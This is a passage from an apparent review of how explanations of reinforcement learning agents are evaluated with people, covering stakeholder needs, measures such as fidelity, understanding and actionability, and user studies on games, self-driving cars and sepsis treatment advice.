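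Context affects the second and third links. Time pressure and workload can weaken the link between information and understanding. A doctor with two minutes to spare will learn less from the chart than the same doctor would in a quiet hour. The stakes affect how much understanding a desideratum requires. A vague idea of how a film recommender works may be enough for someone to trust it, but trusting a system that recommends drug doses requires more. People also want more information after an outcome they dislike. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanations changed how fair people found a result only if it had violated their expectations. A study that shows participants only results they expected could therefore miss an explanation's effect.

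The model has five classes of stakeholder, and Langer and colleagues discuss two typical desiderata for each:

| Class | In the sepsis case | Typical desiderata |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The doctor on duty | Usability, the right amount of trust |
| Developers | The engineers who built the agent | Verification, performance |
| Affected parties | The woman | Fairness, ethical decisions |
| Deployers | The manager who chose to install the agent | Acceptance by staff, legal compliance |
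| Regulators | The authority that sets the rules | Trustworthiness, accountability |

Preece and colleagues put the hospital's director and the doctor in the same group, but Langer and colleagues give the person who installs the system a separate class. Their full list contains 29 desiderata from more than 100 publications. Most of these publications claim that explanations help with a desideratum, but few tested the claim. When a publication did not name who held a desideratum, Langer and colleagues mostly used common sense to assign it. The list is therefore a good source of hypotheses about what stakeholders want, but weak evidence for those hypotheses.

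The same explanation can succeed for one stakeholder and fail for another. In one experiment, Langer and colleagues gave participants extra information about an automated system for selecting job applicants. They found the system more transparent but less acceptable. That result would be a success for a regulator who wanted transparency, but not for the company using the system.

### Having a property and being able to tell

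Langer and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a system can satisfy a desideratum. The system satisfies it *substantially* if it has the desired property, for example if the sepsis agent really treats older patients fairly. It satisfies it *epistemically*, for a particular stakeholder, if that person can tell whether and to what extent the system has the property. Explanations can help satisfy every desideratum epistemically but often do little to satisfy it substantially. For example, a regulator might learn from an excellent explanation that the agent withholds vasopressors from people over 80 for no medical reason. This helps the regulator assess the agent's fairness but doesn't change how the agent treats patients.

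Understanding an agent better can directly give people what they want from an explanation. For example, a doctor who wants to keep control of treatment decisions can make them more independently by understanding the agent's advice. But better understanding can also reduce trust. A doctor who knows little about the agent may trust it because its faults are not obvious. After learning that the training records contained very few patients like the woman being treated, the doctor can better judge how far to trust the agent, and will probably trust it less.

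A safety driver had a similar experience in the study *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a real car's *planner*, the software that chooses its path, on 80 hours of expert driving. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of good behaviour. They then added a layer that described each situation in concepts such as "Close to cyclist", and showed the probability of each concept on the dashboard.

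In tests on a private track, the car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the probability of "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that nobody had configured the planner to receive data about cyclists, and that it had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate emergency system had stopped the car each time. The explanation didn't make the planner safer, but it gave the driver a good reason to be cautious. The explanation would have counted as a failure in a study that defined success as higher trust.

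The distinction also helps find the fault when an explanation disappoints. Langer and colleagues recommend working backwards along the chain. Suppose the hospital introduces the bar chart, and its doctors still can't tell whether the agent treats older patients fairly. They lack the necessary understanding, so the next step is to check the information the chart gives them. A chart about one patient can't show a pattern across hundreds, so the hospital needs a method that compares groups. But if the doctors can already show that the agent is unfair, a better explanation won't make it fair, and the developer has to change the agent.

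### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

Langer and colleagues accept that understanding comes in different degrees and kinds, and suggest studying it through people's *mental models*, their internal pictures of how a system works. A researcher writing test questions needs something more specific. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) use situation awareness, a concept from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field developed it partly for pilots who had to keep track of what an automated cockpit was doing.

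SAFE-AI has three levels. *Perception* means knowing what the agent did and what information it had. The doctor knows that the agent recommended the vasopressor and that the woman's charted fluid total was four litres. *Comprehension* means knowing how the agent's goals led to that action, which in this case requires knowing about the penalty for fluid overload. *Projection* means being able to predict what the agent will do next or would do in other circumstances, such as if the woman had received only two litres.

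People can understand an agent at one level and not at another, so a test that covers only one level would miss gaps at the others. A doctor may follow the agent's reasoning without noticing that a colleague mistyped the fluid total. Another doctor may predict the agent's advice correctly, having noticed that it recommends vasopressors for almost everyone, without knowing why it does so.

The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a task partway through, ask participants questions about each level of situation awareness, and compare the answers with the facts. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) used SAGAT with people working with machines to find out which explanations support which level. Freezing the task is easy in a simulator but hardly possible at a real bedside, so SAGAT is better suited to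 research and training than to checking a system in use.

Kenny and colleagues also tested whether understanding the car's behaviour helps people predict it. On the track, the car had kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display showed a high probability for "Close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles, it set off again. The researchers then showed recordings of such events to nine professional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Before and after seeing the explanations, participants chose the most likely reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if the situation were different.

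With the explanations, eight of the nine professionals and 27 of the other 30 participants chose better reasons. People whose grasp of the reason improved more also tended to improve more in their predictions. In another online study, 100 people watched recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Explanations improved their situation awareness in surprising situations and did not reduce it in ordinary ones. All these participants were watching a screen and had no car to control, but their results agree with those of the drivers on the track.

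In SAFE-AI, Sanneman and Shah also advise designers to consider people's workload when deciding what an explanation should contain and how often to give one. For example, a doctor might be able to answer every SAGAT question correctly after ten minutes with a chart, but be too busy to study it for that long.

### Four ways to judge the same explanation

Researchers who report that an explanation "works" may mean any of four things. The sepsis chart has high *fidelity* if its bars match the component Q-values that the agent computes. *Felt understanding* is what the doctor reports when a researcher asks whether the chart was clear. *Tested understanding* is what the doctor can do with the chart, such as predicting the agent's advice for a patient with the same blood pressure but clear lungs. Gyevnar and Towers define *actionability*, in *Objective Metrics For Human-subjects Evaluation In Explainable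 Reinforcement Learning*, as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour.

A doctor might take the survival score of 5.5 to mean a 55% chance of living. The chart has high fidelity and the doctor finds it clear, but the doctor would fail a test of understanding that included a question about the woman's chances. A second doctor reads the same chart correctly and can predict the agent's advice for any patient. But the hospital's protocol already requires the vasopressor in this situation, so the chart does not change the treatment and is not actionable for this doctor.

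Fidelity measures how accurately an explanation describes the agent, so an explanation with high fidelity can still be wrong about the world. Kenny and colleagues' car repeatedly braked beside a traffic cone while the display showed a high probability for "Approaching stopped vehicle". The driver blamed the cone, but after the team removed it, the car braked in the same place. The planner had detected a vehicle that did not exist, and the display accurately reported that detection.

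The researchers call these explanations causally faithful because the concept scores are the only input to the layer that ranks possible paths. That guarantees that the scores matter to the decision, but a score may not measure the concept it is named after, which could mislead a driver. When the researchers checked the concepts against labelled driving data, precision averaged 23%, so most scenes in which the network detected a given concept did not carry that label.

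The definition of actionability also has a gap, because it does not require behaviour to change for the better. An explanation that persuades a doctor to give a harmful dose is as actionable as one that prevents it. A researcher who finds that explanations changed treatment still has to show that the change was an improvement, which may be hard in intensive care.

### Objective measures and their weaknesses

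Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to record what people do with an explanation as well as what they say about it. They propose measures for debugging and teaming. Their idea of debugging includes checks before an agent goes into use and investigations after something has gone wrong. In teaming, people supervise an agent, get help from it or work beside it.

| Purpose | Measure | What the researcher records | Main weaknesses |
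|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Next-action prediction | Whether people can say what the agent will do next | Sometimes easy to guess; shows little about long tasks; difficult with very many possible actions |
| Debugging | Goal prediction | Whether people can pick the agent's goal from a list | Researchers must write several reward functions and train an agent on each |
| Debugging | Sub-goal prediction | Whether people can name the agent's next intermediate goal | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
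| Debugging | Counterfactual policy | Whether people can find a change that would alter the agent's action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Debugging | Time taken | How long people need to answer | Very noisy |
| Teaming | Task completion | How much the team achieves | A team may do well without any explanation |
| Teaming | Conflict between agents | How often teammates obstruct each other or duplicate work | Difficult to measure |
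| Teaming | Time taken | How long the team needs | Very noisy; speed may have little to do with the explanation |

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate the measures with an invented game in which an agent controls a soldier who protects villagers from skeletons. In the teaming version, a person controls a villager who has to tend a farm. If the agent explains that it is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south, the villager can move closer and keep farming safely. Over many episodes, useful explanations should raise the team's score.

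The prediction tests also require that the explanation not contain the answer. A researcher can't test a sentence that states the agent's next action by asking what the agent will do next. Counterfactual explanations cause the same problem. The doctor might be glad to know that the agent would have recommended fluid if the woman had received 1.5 litres less, but asking what would have changed the advice would then test only memory. Researchers who rely on one measure may therefore avoid explanations that would be useful in practice. They can get around this problem by explaining one case and asking about another.

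Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that gets no explanation in every study. Some agents are easy to predict, so without such a group nobody can tell whether a score of 60% reflects the explanation or common sense. As an alternative, they suggest telling that group what the agent will do next without saying why.

All these measures concern people who build or work with an agent. None would show whether the woman's daughter could challenge a decision, or whether a regulator could determine who was accountable for it. Researchers could build similar tests for relatives and regulators, for example by planting a mistake in a fictional case and recording whether relatives find it.

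### Identifying the goal of a *Ms. Pacman* agent

The fullest trial of goal prediction so far is Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. The researchers trained four agents on the Atari game *Ms. Pacman*, in which a player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. Each agent had a different reward function:

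- The first agent earned a point for every dot.
- The second earned a point for every energy pill and every blue ghost.
- The third earned half a point for each time step it survived.
- The fourth lost half a point for each time step it stayed alive, so it did best by dying quickly.

No sensible player would adopt the last goal, but the researchers included it because developers also need to spot irrational behaviour.

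The researchers recruited 100 adults in North America and the UK through Prolific and paid each £5 for a survey that took a median of 14 minutes. After answering questions to check that they understood the task, participants saw four kinds of explanation in random order. For each kind, they answered four questions about which goal the agent was pursuing and said how confident they were in each answer, giving 400 answers per kind. Then they rated the explanations overall.

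Two methods dealt with the agent's future. One showed a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, and the other summarised the agent's expected rewards over the next 40 time steps in words and a chart. The other two, the saliency method SARFA and a sentence naming the agent's next action, dealt only with that action. Random guessing would get 25% of the answers right.

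| Explanation | Correct goals | Rated help in understanding the goal (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video beat guessing for all four goals. With the reward summary, participants recognised the agent whose goal was to die in 50.5% of cases, probably because only that agent had negative rewards, so noticing a minus sign was enough. Their accuracy for the other three goals averaged about 30%.

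The sentence naming the next action worked best for the agent whose goal was to survive, with 46.5% of answers correct. But participants chose "survive" in 144 of the 400 questions about this method, across all goals. Choosing it that often at random would give about 36% correct answers for that agent, so some of the apparent success reflects a popular guess. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants seem to have had their own ideas about which parts of the screen would matter for each goal, and these did not match the parts the network relied on.

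People's ratings of how helpful an explanation was were a poor guide to how accurately they answered. They rated the sentence about the next action almost as helpful as the video, although they were right little more than half as often with it. They rated the reward summary lowest, although it came second in accuracy. With the video, more confident answers were more often correct, at 60.3% for "very confident" answers and 31.2% for "unconfident" ones. With the sentence about the next action, only 20.8% of "very confident" answers were correct, which is worse than guessing. With saliency maps, participants felt confident or very confident about 188 answers, and about three-quarters of those were wrong.

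Here an explanation clearly had some of the four properties without the others. A sentence that correctly names the agent's next action is completely faithful in what it states, and people felt that it helped them understand, but it barely helped them identify the agent's goal. The survey measured tested understanding of a kind that a developer would need for debugging. Towers and colleagues describe their test as a measure of actionability, but nobody in the survey repaired an agent or decided whether to use one.

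The study does not show that saliency maps are useless, because they mark what affects a single action, and Towers and colleagues asked about a long-term goal, which suits methods that show the future. Puri and colleagues tested their saliency method, SARFA, by measuring how well people solved chess puzzles with it, a task that depends much more on the next move. The video also lets people see the agent play, and many might have recognised the goal from any clip of similar length. The survey had no group that only watched the agent, although the sentence about the next action comes close to the baseline that Gyevnar and Towers suggest.

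Towers and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their study. Some participants said that the survey or the explanations confused them. There were only four questions per method and no attention checks during the main part, and the agents sometimes played badly even when judged by their own goals. The two methods that did best also came from Towers's earlier research. Even so, the low scores for three of the four methods are hard to dismiss, because Towers had also helped to propose one of the methods that did little better than chance.

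Response time was a noisy measure, as Gyevnar and Towers had warned. For three of the methods, correct and incorrect answers took about equally long. For the sentence about the next action, correct answers took longer, perhaps because people had to imagine how the action might serve each goal.

### Causal explanations in *StarCraft II*

Madumal and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested whether causal explanations help people understand an agent, and whether better understanding makes people trust it more. They split 120 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk into four equal groups, who watched an agent play *StarCraft II*. One group saw only the video. Another also got explanations that named a variable an action was likely to increase. A third got causal chains, and the fourth got more detailed chains.

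Participants first learned to tell the agent's actions apart. They then watched five 15-second clips, and those in the groups with explanations could ask why the agent had taken an action or why it had not taken another. Next, they watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, choosing from three options or answering "I don't know". In half of these clips, the behaviour followed a causal chain they had already seen, but with different numbers, while the other half required them to combine several chains. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" one and a wrong prediction none, so the maximum was 16 and always answering "I don't know" would score 8.

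| Group | Mean prediction score (out of 16) |
|---|---|
| Causal chains | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal chains | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

The group with causal chains did significantly better than the group with only the video (p = 0.006) and the group with relevant variables (p = 0.034). The group with detailed chains did not do significantly better than either of those two groups. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed, at about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with causal chains and 4.2 with the video alone. The gain is worthwhile but modest, and people who had seen the causal chains still got about a third of their predictions wrong.

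Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales. They found causal chains significantly more complete, satisfying and sufficient in detail than explanations based on relevant variables. But the causal-chain group did not report understanding significantly more than the relevant-variables group or the group that had only the video. Self-ratings can therefore fail to reveal a success, since predictions improved here without a clear rise in how much participants felt they understood. They can also fail to reveal a failure, as in the *Ms. Pacman* survey, where people often felt that they understood more than they did.

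The explanations made no significant difference to trust. Participants rated how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. Average ratings were higher with causal chains, but not by enough to rule out chance in a study of this size. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

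If the second suggestion is right, the lack of an effect on trust is not a failure, because people who understand a mediocre player should not trust it very much. A trust scale alone can't show whether an explanation has succeeded, because the right score depends on how good the agent is. A better test would check whether the explanations raise trust in a strong agent and lower it in a weak one.

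### Why researchers should still ask for opinions

Gyevnar and Towers would keep subjective questions, which are useful because doctors may never open an explanation they dislike. In the *Ms. Pacman* survey, the reward summary came second for accuracy, but participants found it the hardest to use. A similar summary in a hospital might go unused, and ratings can reveal this before the hospital spends money on training.

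Detecting overconfidence requires asking people how confident they are. A doctor who misreads a chart but finds it confusing will probably call a colleague, while one who misreads it confidently may act on the mistake. Towers and colleagues warn that such overconfidence could be a critical problem wherever misunderstanding an explanation has serious consequences. The most useful result of a study may therefore be how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, which requires measuring both.

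Some of the desiderata on Langer and colleagues' list, including satisfaction and confidence, are also partly about how people feel. The woman's daughter may want an honest reason that she can accept, and only she can say whether she accepts the one she is given. Her opinion doesn't show whether the reason is true, so her rating is informative only alongside a measure of fidelity.

Opinions are also hard to measure well. Gyevnar and Towers point out that answers can depend on how a question is worded and who takes part, and that researchers often borrow questionnaires without knowing much about survey design. They mainly criticize papers that declare an explanation successful based on such ratings, without testing with its intended audience whether it serves its purpose.

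### Shared tests and scoreboards

Explanations would be easier to compare if everyone used the same tests. The *Ms. Pacman* and *StarCraft II* studies used different games, questions and scoring, so nobody can tell whether causal chains would have worked better than the video. Gyevnar and Towers call for standard benchmarks for this reason. In September 2024, researchers at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, discussed a shared collection of tests they called the "xAI gym". According to *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, it would contain standard environments, trained agents, data with known answers and evaluation methods, and other researchers could add their own.

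The same working group warned that researchers could end up using such a collection to compete for high scores instead of learning about explanations. They believed that this had already happened in other parts of AI and would be difficult to avoid. The *Ms. Pacman* survey suggests how it could happen here, because participants could use a minus sign to identify the agent whose goal was to die. A developer who cared only about the score could design explanations around such giveaways and score well without teaching users anything about how the agent behaves.

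The group also distinguished among studies with live participants, tests that use stored human data or models of people, and measurements of a method's own properties, such as its speed. Stored data would allow tests on a much larger scale. But data about how people responded to old explanations may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a new kind, and a method that did well with a simulated user might still confuse a real one.

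The group proposed that the xAI gym report several characteristics of each method on a spider chart, to make a simple ranking harder. Authors could still advertise only the result that flattered their method. The group also pointed to preregistration, a practice in psychology where researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. A team that had named its intended recipients and its measure of success in advance could not switch to satisfaction ratings after the predictions turned out badly.

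## Whether different recipients need different explanations

Puiutta and Veith's argument depends on the premise that recipients, above all non-experts, need explanations suited to them. This premise combines three claims:

- Recipients ask different questions about an agent.
- Recipients understand the same explanation differently.
- Recipients do better, for example by catching more of the agent's mistakes, when someone tailors the explanation to them.

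Producing separate explanations is worth the effort only if different explanations work best for different people. A doctor on duty and a patient's daughter may ask different questions, but one good page could answer both. The daughter may also find a reward chart harder to understand than the doctor does, but it could still be the explanation she understands best.

### What recipients ask

Most stakeholder models assign questions to people by reasoning about their work, but Hoffman and colleagues interviewed professionals and found that people in different roles sometimes need the same explanation. Zöller and colleagues made a more direct comparison, though outside reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes their study, in which 36 people with varied expertise assessed the explanations of an AutoML system,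 which builds machine learning models automatically. Participants without machine learning expertise prioritized a simplified copy of the finished model. Machine learning experts focused on the steps the system had taken to build the model, and only they gained a better understanding of how it learned.

This supports the claim that recipients ask different questions, although 36 people is a small sample to divide into groups, and people may not perform better with the explanations they choose. Other studies included only one kind of recipient. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) reports a laboratory study of explanations for an automated vehicle's decisions, with 83 participants. All held a US driving licence, and about 60% were over 50. Their answers can show what drivers want to know, but not whether an accident investigator would ask something else.

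### Maps and reward bars for 124 non-experts

Anderson and colleagues tested whether saliency maps and reward decomposition help laypeople understand an agent. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, bars for each type of expected reward, or both.

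All participants worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason, then saw what the agent did, along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions for four basic concepts, such as the agent's aim of maximising its score, with small adjustments for further insights or errors.

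Only the group with both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the group with no explanation (p = 0.005). Anderson and colleagues also found that participants who saw reward bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

Maps and bars also drew attention to different things:

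| What participants mentioned | People who mentioned it | How many had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its score | 46 | 36 had seen reward bars |
| The agent considers future rewards | 13 | 9 had seen reward bars |
| The agent expects penalties it should not expect | 8 | 8 had seen reward bars |
| The agent behaves differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had seen saliency maps |

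The unwarranted penalties for damaging friendly forts were a real flaw in the agent. All eight people who noticed it had seen reward bars, which were shown to about half of the participants. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 256. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers picked these four topics out of 18 for showing interesting differences. Most people who saw the bars still missed the flaw.

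Predictions did not improve steadily in any group. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without an explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for an explanation to help. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing. At one of these two, everyone who had only reward bars predicted incorrectly. The agent's own health was important to that decision, and the bars did not show how important.

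At three more decisions, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. Some participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account, and one complained that it was "confusing all around". Their group also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The explanations that helped people describe the agent best could therefore make it harder to predict a particular move.

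Anderson and colleagues conclude that one type of explanation does not fit all people, citing the wide range of scores within each group. But scores can also vary because some participants tried harder, wrote more clearly or had played more strategy games. Each participant used only one of the four treatments, so the researchers could not see whether a person who did badly with bars would have done better with maps. Their results show that explanations differ in what they reveal and in which situations they help, but not that different recipients need different explanations.

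### Why one pool of participants cannot settle the question

Suppose a hospital tests two explanations of the sepsis agent, a reward chart and a plain sentence, on doctors and on patients' relatives. Each person answers ten questions about what the agent would do. The invented scores below show three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Doctors with chart | Doctors with sentence | Relatives with chart | Relatives with sentence |
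|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives understand less | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Relatives gain more from the chart | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Relatives do better with the sentence | 9 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

If relatives simply understand less, or gain more from the chart than doctors do, the hospital should still show everyone the chart. It needs two explanations only if relatives do better with the sentence. Statisticians look for such differences by testing for an *interaction*. If $y(e,g)$ is the average score of group $g$ with explanation $e$, the interaction is

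$$\left[y(\text{chart},\text{doctors})-y(\text{sentence},\text{doctors})\right]-\left[y(\text{chart},\text{relatives})-y(\text{sentence},\text{relatives})\right]$$

A nonzero interaction means that the choice of explanation matters more to one group than to the other. The groups need different explanations only if the two brackets have opposite signs.

A study that recruits only laypeople, as is common in XRL, can fill in at most the relatives' half of the table. *ACTER* (2024) tested counterfactual explanations on non-experts and found that they did not help people diagnose and correct an agent's failures, although people rated the paper's own explanations higher than the alternative. The paper leaves open whether people familiar with reinforcement learning would benefit, so a developer can't tell whether the method is weak or the participants were the wrong ones. *Explainable Reinforcement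 Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) also tests its explanations on people who are not AI experts. Its participants were between 19 and 73 years old, but it does not compare them with engineers.

Giving experts and novices the same explanation does not show whether they need different ones. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), a study of machine learning in general, novices rated explanations more highly than experts did, and experts were more critical of their completeness and detail. The difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.082). Even a clear difference would not have shown that a more detailed explanation would help experts or harm novices.

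### The same policy as a tree, a text and a program

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) came closer to the comparison that the premise requires. They explained one policy for a self-driving car in four formats: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of that text, and a program of if-else statements. All four contained the same information, so any difference in the results came from the format.

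The researchers recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one format. Participants watched four short clips of the car on a simulated motorway, chose its next moves from five options and said how confident they were. They then received the explanation and answered the same questions again. The main score combined correctness with confidence:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i}-\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

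Here $\delta$ is $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, $c$ is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ stand for after and before the explanation. Someone who moves from a very confident wrong answer (0.8) to a very confident right one gains 1.6 points on that question. The highest possible score is 8.

People with the tree scored about 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text, and correctly answered about 1.3 more of the four questions after the explanation. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program, so a hospital that relied only on their opinions would have chosen a worse format.

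The less experience people had with computer science, the smaller the advantage of the tree and the program over the simplified text. This interaction between experience and explanation format supports the claim that people understand the same explanation differently. One participant with little or no programming experience called the program "functionally useless" for the task.

Inexperienced people may still be better off with the tree than the text. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience with computer science, yet the tree beat the text by more than one question in four across the whole sample, so it probably helped most of the inexperienced people too, though by less. The evidence that experience matters is also limited, because only about a dozen experienced people saw each of the four formats and participants rated their own experience.

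The policy was also simple. Tambwekar and Gombolay took it from a collection of 200 decision trees that people had specified, and it checked at most three conditions before choosing an action. A policy learned by a neural network might need a tree with hundreds of branches, and the format that works best for three conditions may be unreadable at that size.

### When explanations help novices and hinder experts

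*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja and colleagues) offers stronger evidence that the best choice can differ between groups. Participants worked with an agent in the building game *Minecraft*. According to *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), novices performed better when the agent reported what it was doing, but not when they saw its full decision tree. Experts performed worse with explanations, presumably because reading them interrupted their play.

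On this evidence, a novice should get a short status report and an expert should get no explanation, at least during the game. "Expert" here means someone skilled at the task, not someone who understands machine learning. An experienced intensive-care doctor could likewise be better off without an explanation while treating a patient. But the agent in the study followed a hand-written policy, so the result may not apply to agents that learn their own.

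Fernandes and Sardinha therefore ran an experiment with a learned agent in *Overcooked-AI*, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. One part of the agent chose among 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and another carried out the movements. The explanations stated the chosen subtask. Thirty-eight people played four sessions with text explanations, spoken explanations or none.

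The explanations had no significant effect on performance. Spoken explanations, but not written ones, weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the voice led people to expect a partner who could plan with them, while this agent only reacted to the current situation. Most participants were used to video games, which could explain the lack of improvement if skilled players gain little from explanations. The experiment had too few novices to confirm this.

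Experience had the opposite association in a study of automated driving. In *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning*, Goldman, Bustin and colleagues (2025) showed simulated drives to 800 people online. Some saw a display with notifications that explained the car's reasoning, and others saw the display without notifications. People who saw the notifications reported significantly less misunderstanding. Notifications also increased understanding among people who had used driver-assistance features before, and among people who had never used them but didn't distrust them at the start.

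Trust rose significantly only in narrower groups, such as people over 60 who had used driver assistance and did not distrust automated features. Age, experience and prior attitudes may affect what people take from an explanation. But a significant result in only one subgroup does not show that it differs from another, because the effect could be the same size in both and the second group too small for it to reach significance. The study also measured subjective understanding, and its car used a planner that calculates possible futures, which need not involve reinforcement learning.

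If both results hold, experience can make an explanation more useful to someone watching a car and less useful to someone busy building in *Minecraft*. To choose a suitable explanation, a designer would then need to know what the person is doing as well as whether they are a novice or an expert.

### Doctors and advice on sepsis

Nagendran and colleagues gave 86 intensive-care doctors (31 senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior) advice from the AI Clinician, a real reinforcement learning agent. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four of them for practice. The doctors saw each patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the agent's recommended doses, or the agent's recommended doses with an explanation. Every doctor experienced all four conditions, and different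 doctors saw the same patient under different conditions.

The table shows how far the additional information moved prescriptions, on average, from those of doctors who saw only the patient's data.

| Additional information | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| The agent's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| The agent's doses with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

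The agent's advice significantly changed prescriptions of both drugs, but adding the explanation had no further measurable effect. Doctors' ratings of the explanation's usefulness were also unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor who could be persuaded, or that the explanation, a list of the features that made the patient typical of a group, was too basic. The list could also have persuaded some doctors and dissuaded others, which an average could hide.

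Doctors' clinical experience was almost unrelated to how closely they followed the agent. Experience had no association with how closely they followed its fluid recommendations (p = 0.862). For the vasopressor, more experienced doctors stayed slightly closer to the recommended dose (r = −0.086, p = 0.047). Nagendran and colleagues describe this correlation as not significant, although the p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Either way, it makes little practical difference because it accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

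These results are only weak evidence against the idea that senior and junior doctors need different explanations. The analysis related experience to following the agent's advice, not to the additional effect of the explanation. If an explanation changes nobody's prescription, we also can't tell from it who would benefit from a better one. However, doctors in training rated the idea of seeing other doctors' doses alongside the agent's more highly than senior doctors did (2.98 against 2.39 out of 5), so the two groups may want different information.

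The same team then moved to a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. As Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, describe, 38 doctors each treated six patients and prescribed doses before and after seeing advice on a large screen. The researchers had invented the advice and made it dangerous in two of the six cases. Four explanations appeared with it:

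- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives
- how the dose would change the predicted risk of death
- the five most important features of the patient
- the three earlier cases that had most influenced the agent's training

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, to find out whether the explanations had helped. They report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that these doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The doctors fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with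 unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small sample.

The doctors seem to have recognised dangerous doses without help from the explanations. But every doctor saw all four explanations, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. The explanations for a given patient were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could hardly have helped doctors spot bad advice. A real agent's explanation might help, for example by showing that the agent had relied on a mistyped blood pressure.

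Junior doctors, those with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors. Junior doctors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations, and senior doctors 91%. Access to a senior colleague may therefore have helped junior doctors catch unsafe recommendations, which is what a tailored explanation is supposed to do.

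The form of advice can still matter a great deal within one profession. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians one of three types of AI advice on six difficult sepsis decisions. The AI system performed significantly worse in complex cases, and doctors who always followed its simple recommendations would have chosen the best treatment in only 31.8% of decisions. The doctors who received those recommendations actually chose it in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for doctors who received a less prescriptive type of advice. A hospital may therefore gain more from finding a form that works for most doctors than from matching forms to individuals.

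### Whether tailoring improves what people do

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) tested tailored explanations directly. Participants guided a simulated car through a city with help from a digital assistant. About 30% of its suggestions were wrong, and participants could recognise these because the explanation referred to something irrelevant, such as the weather.

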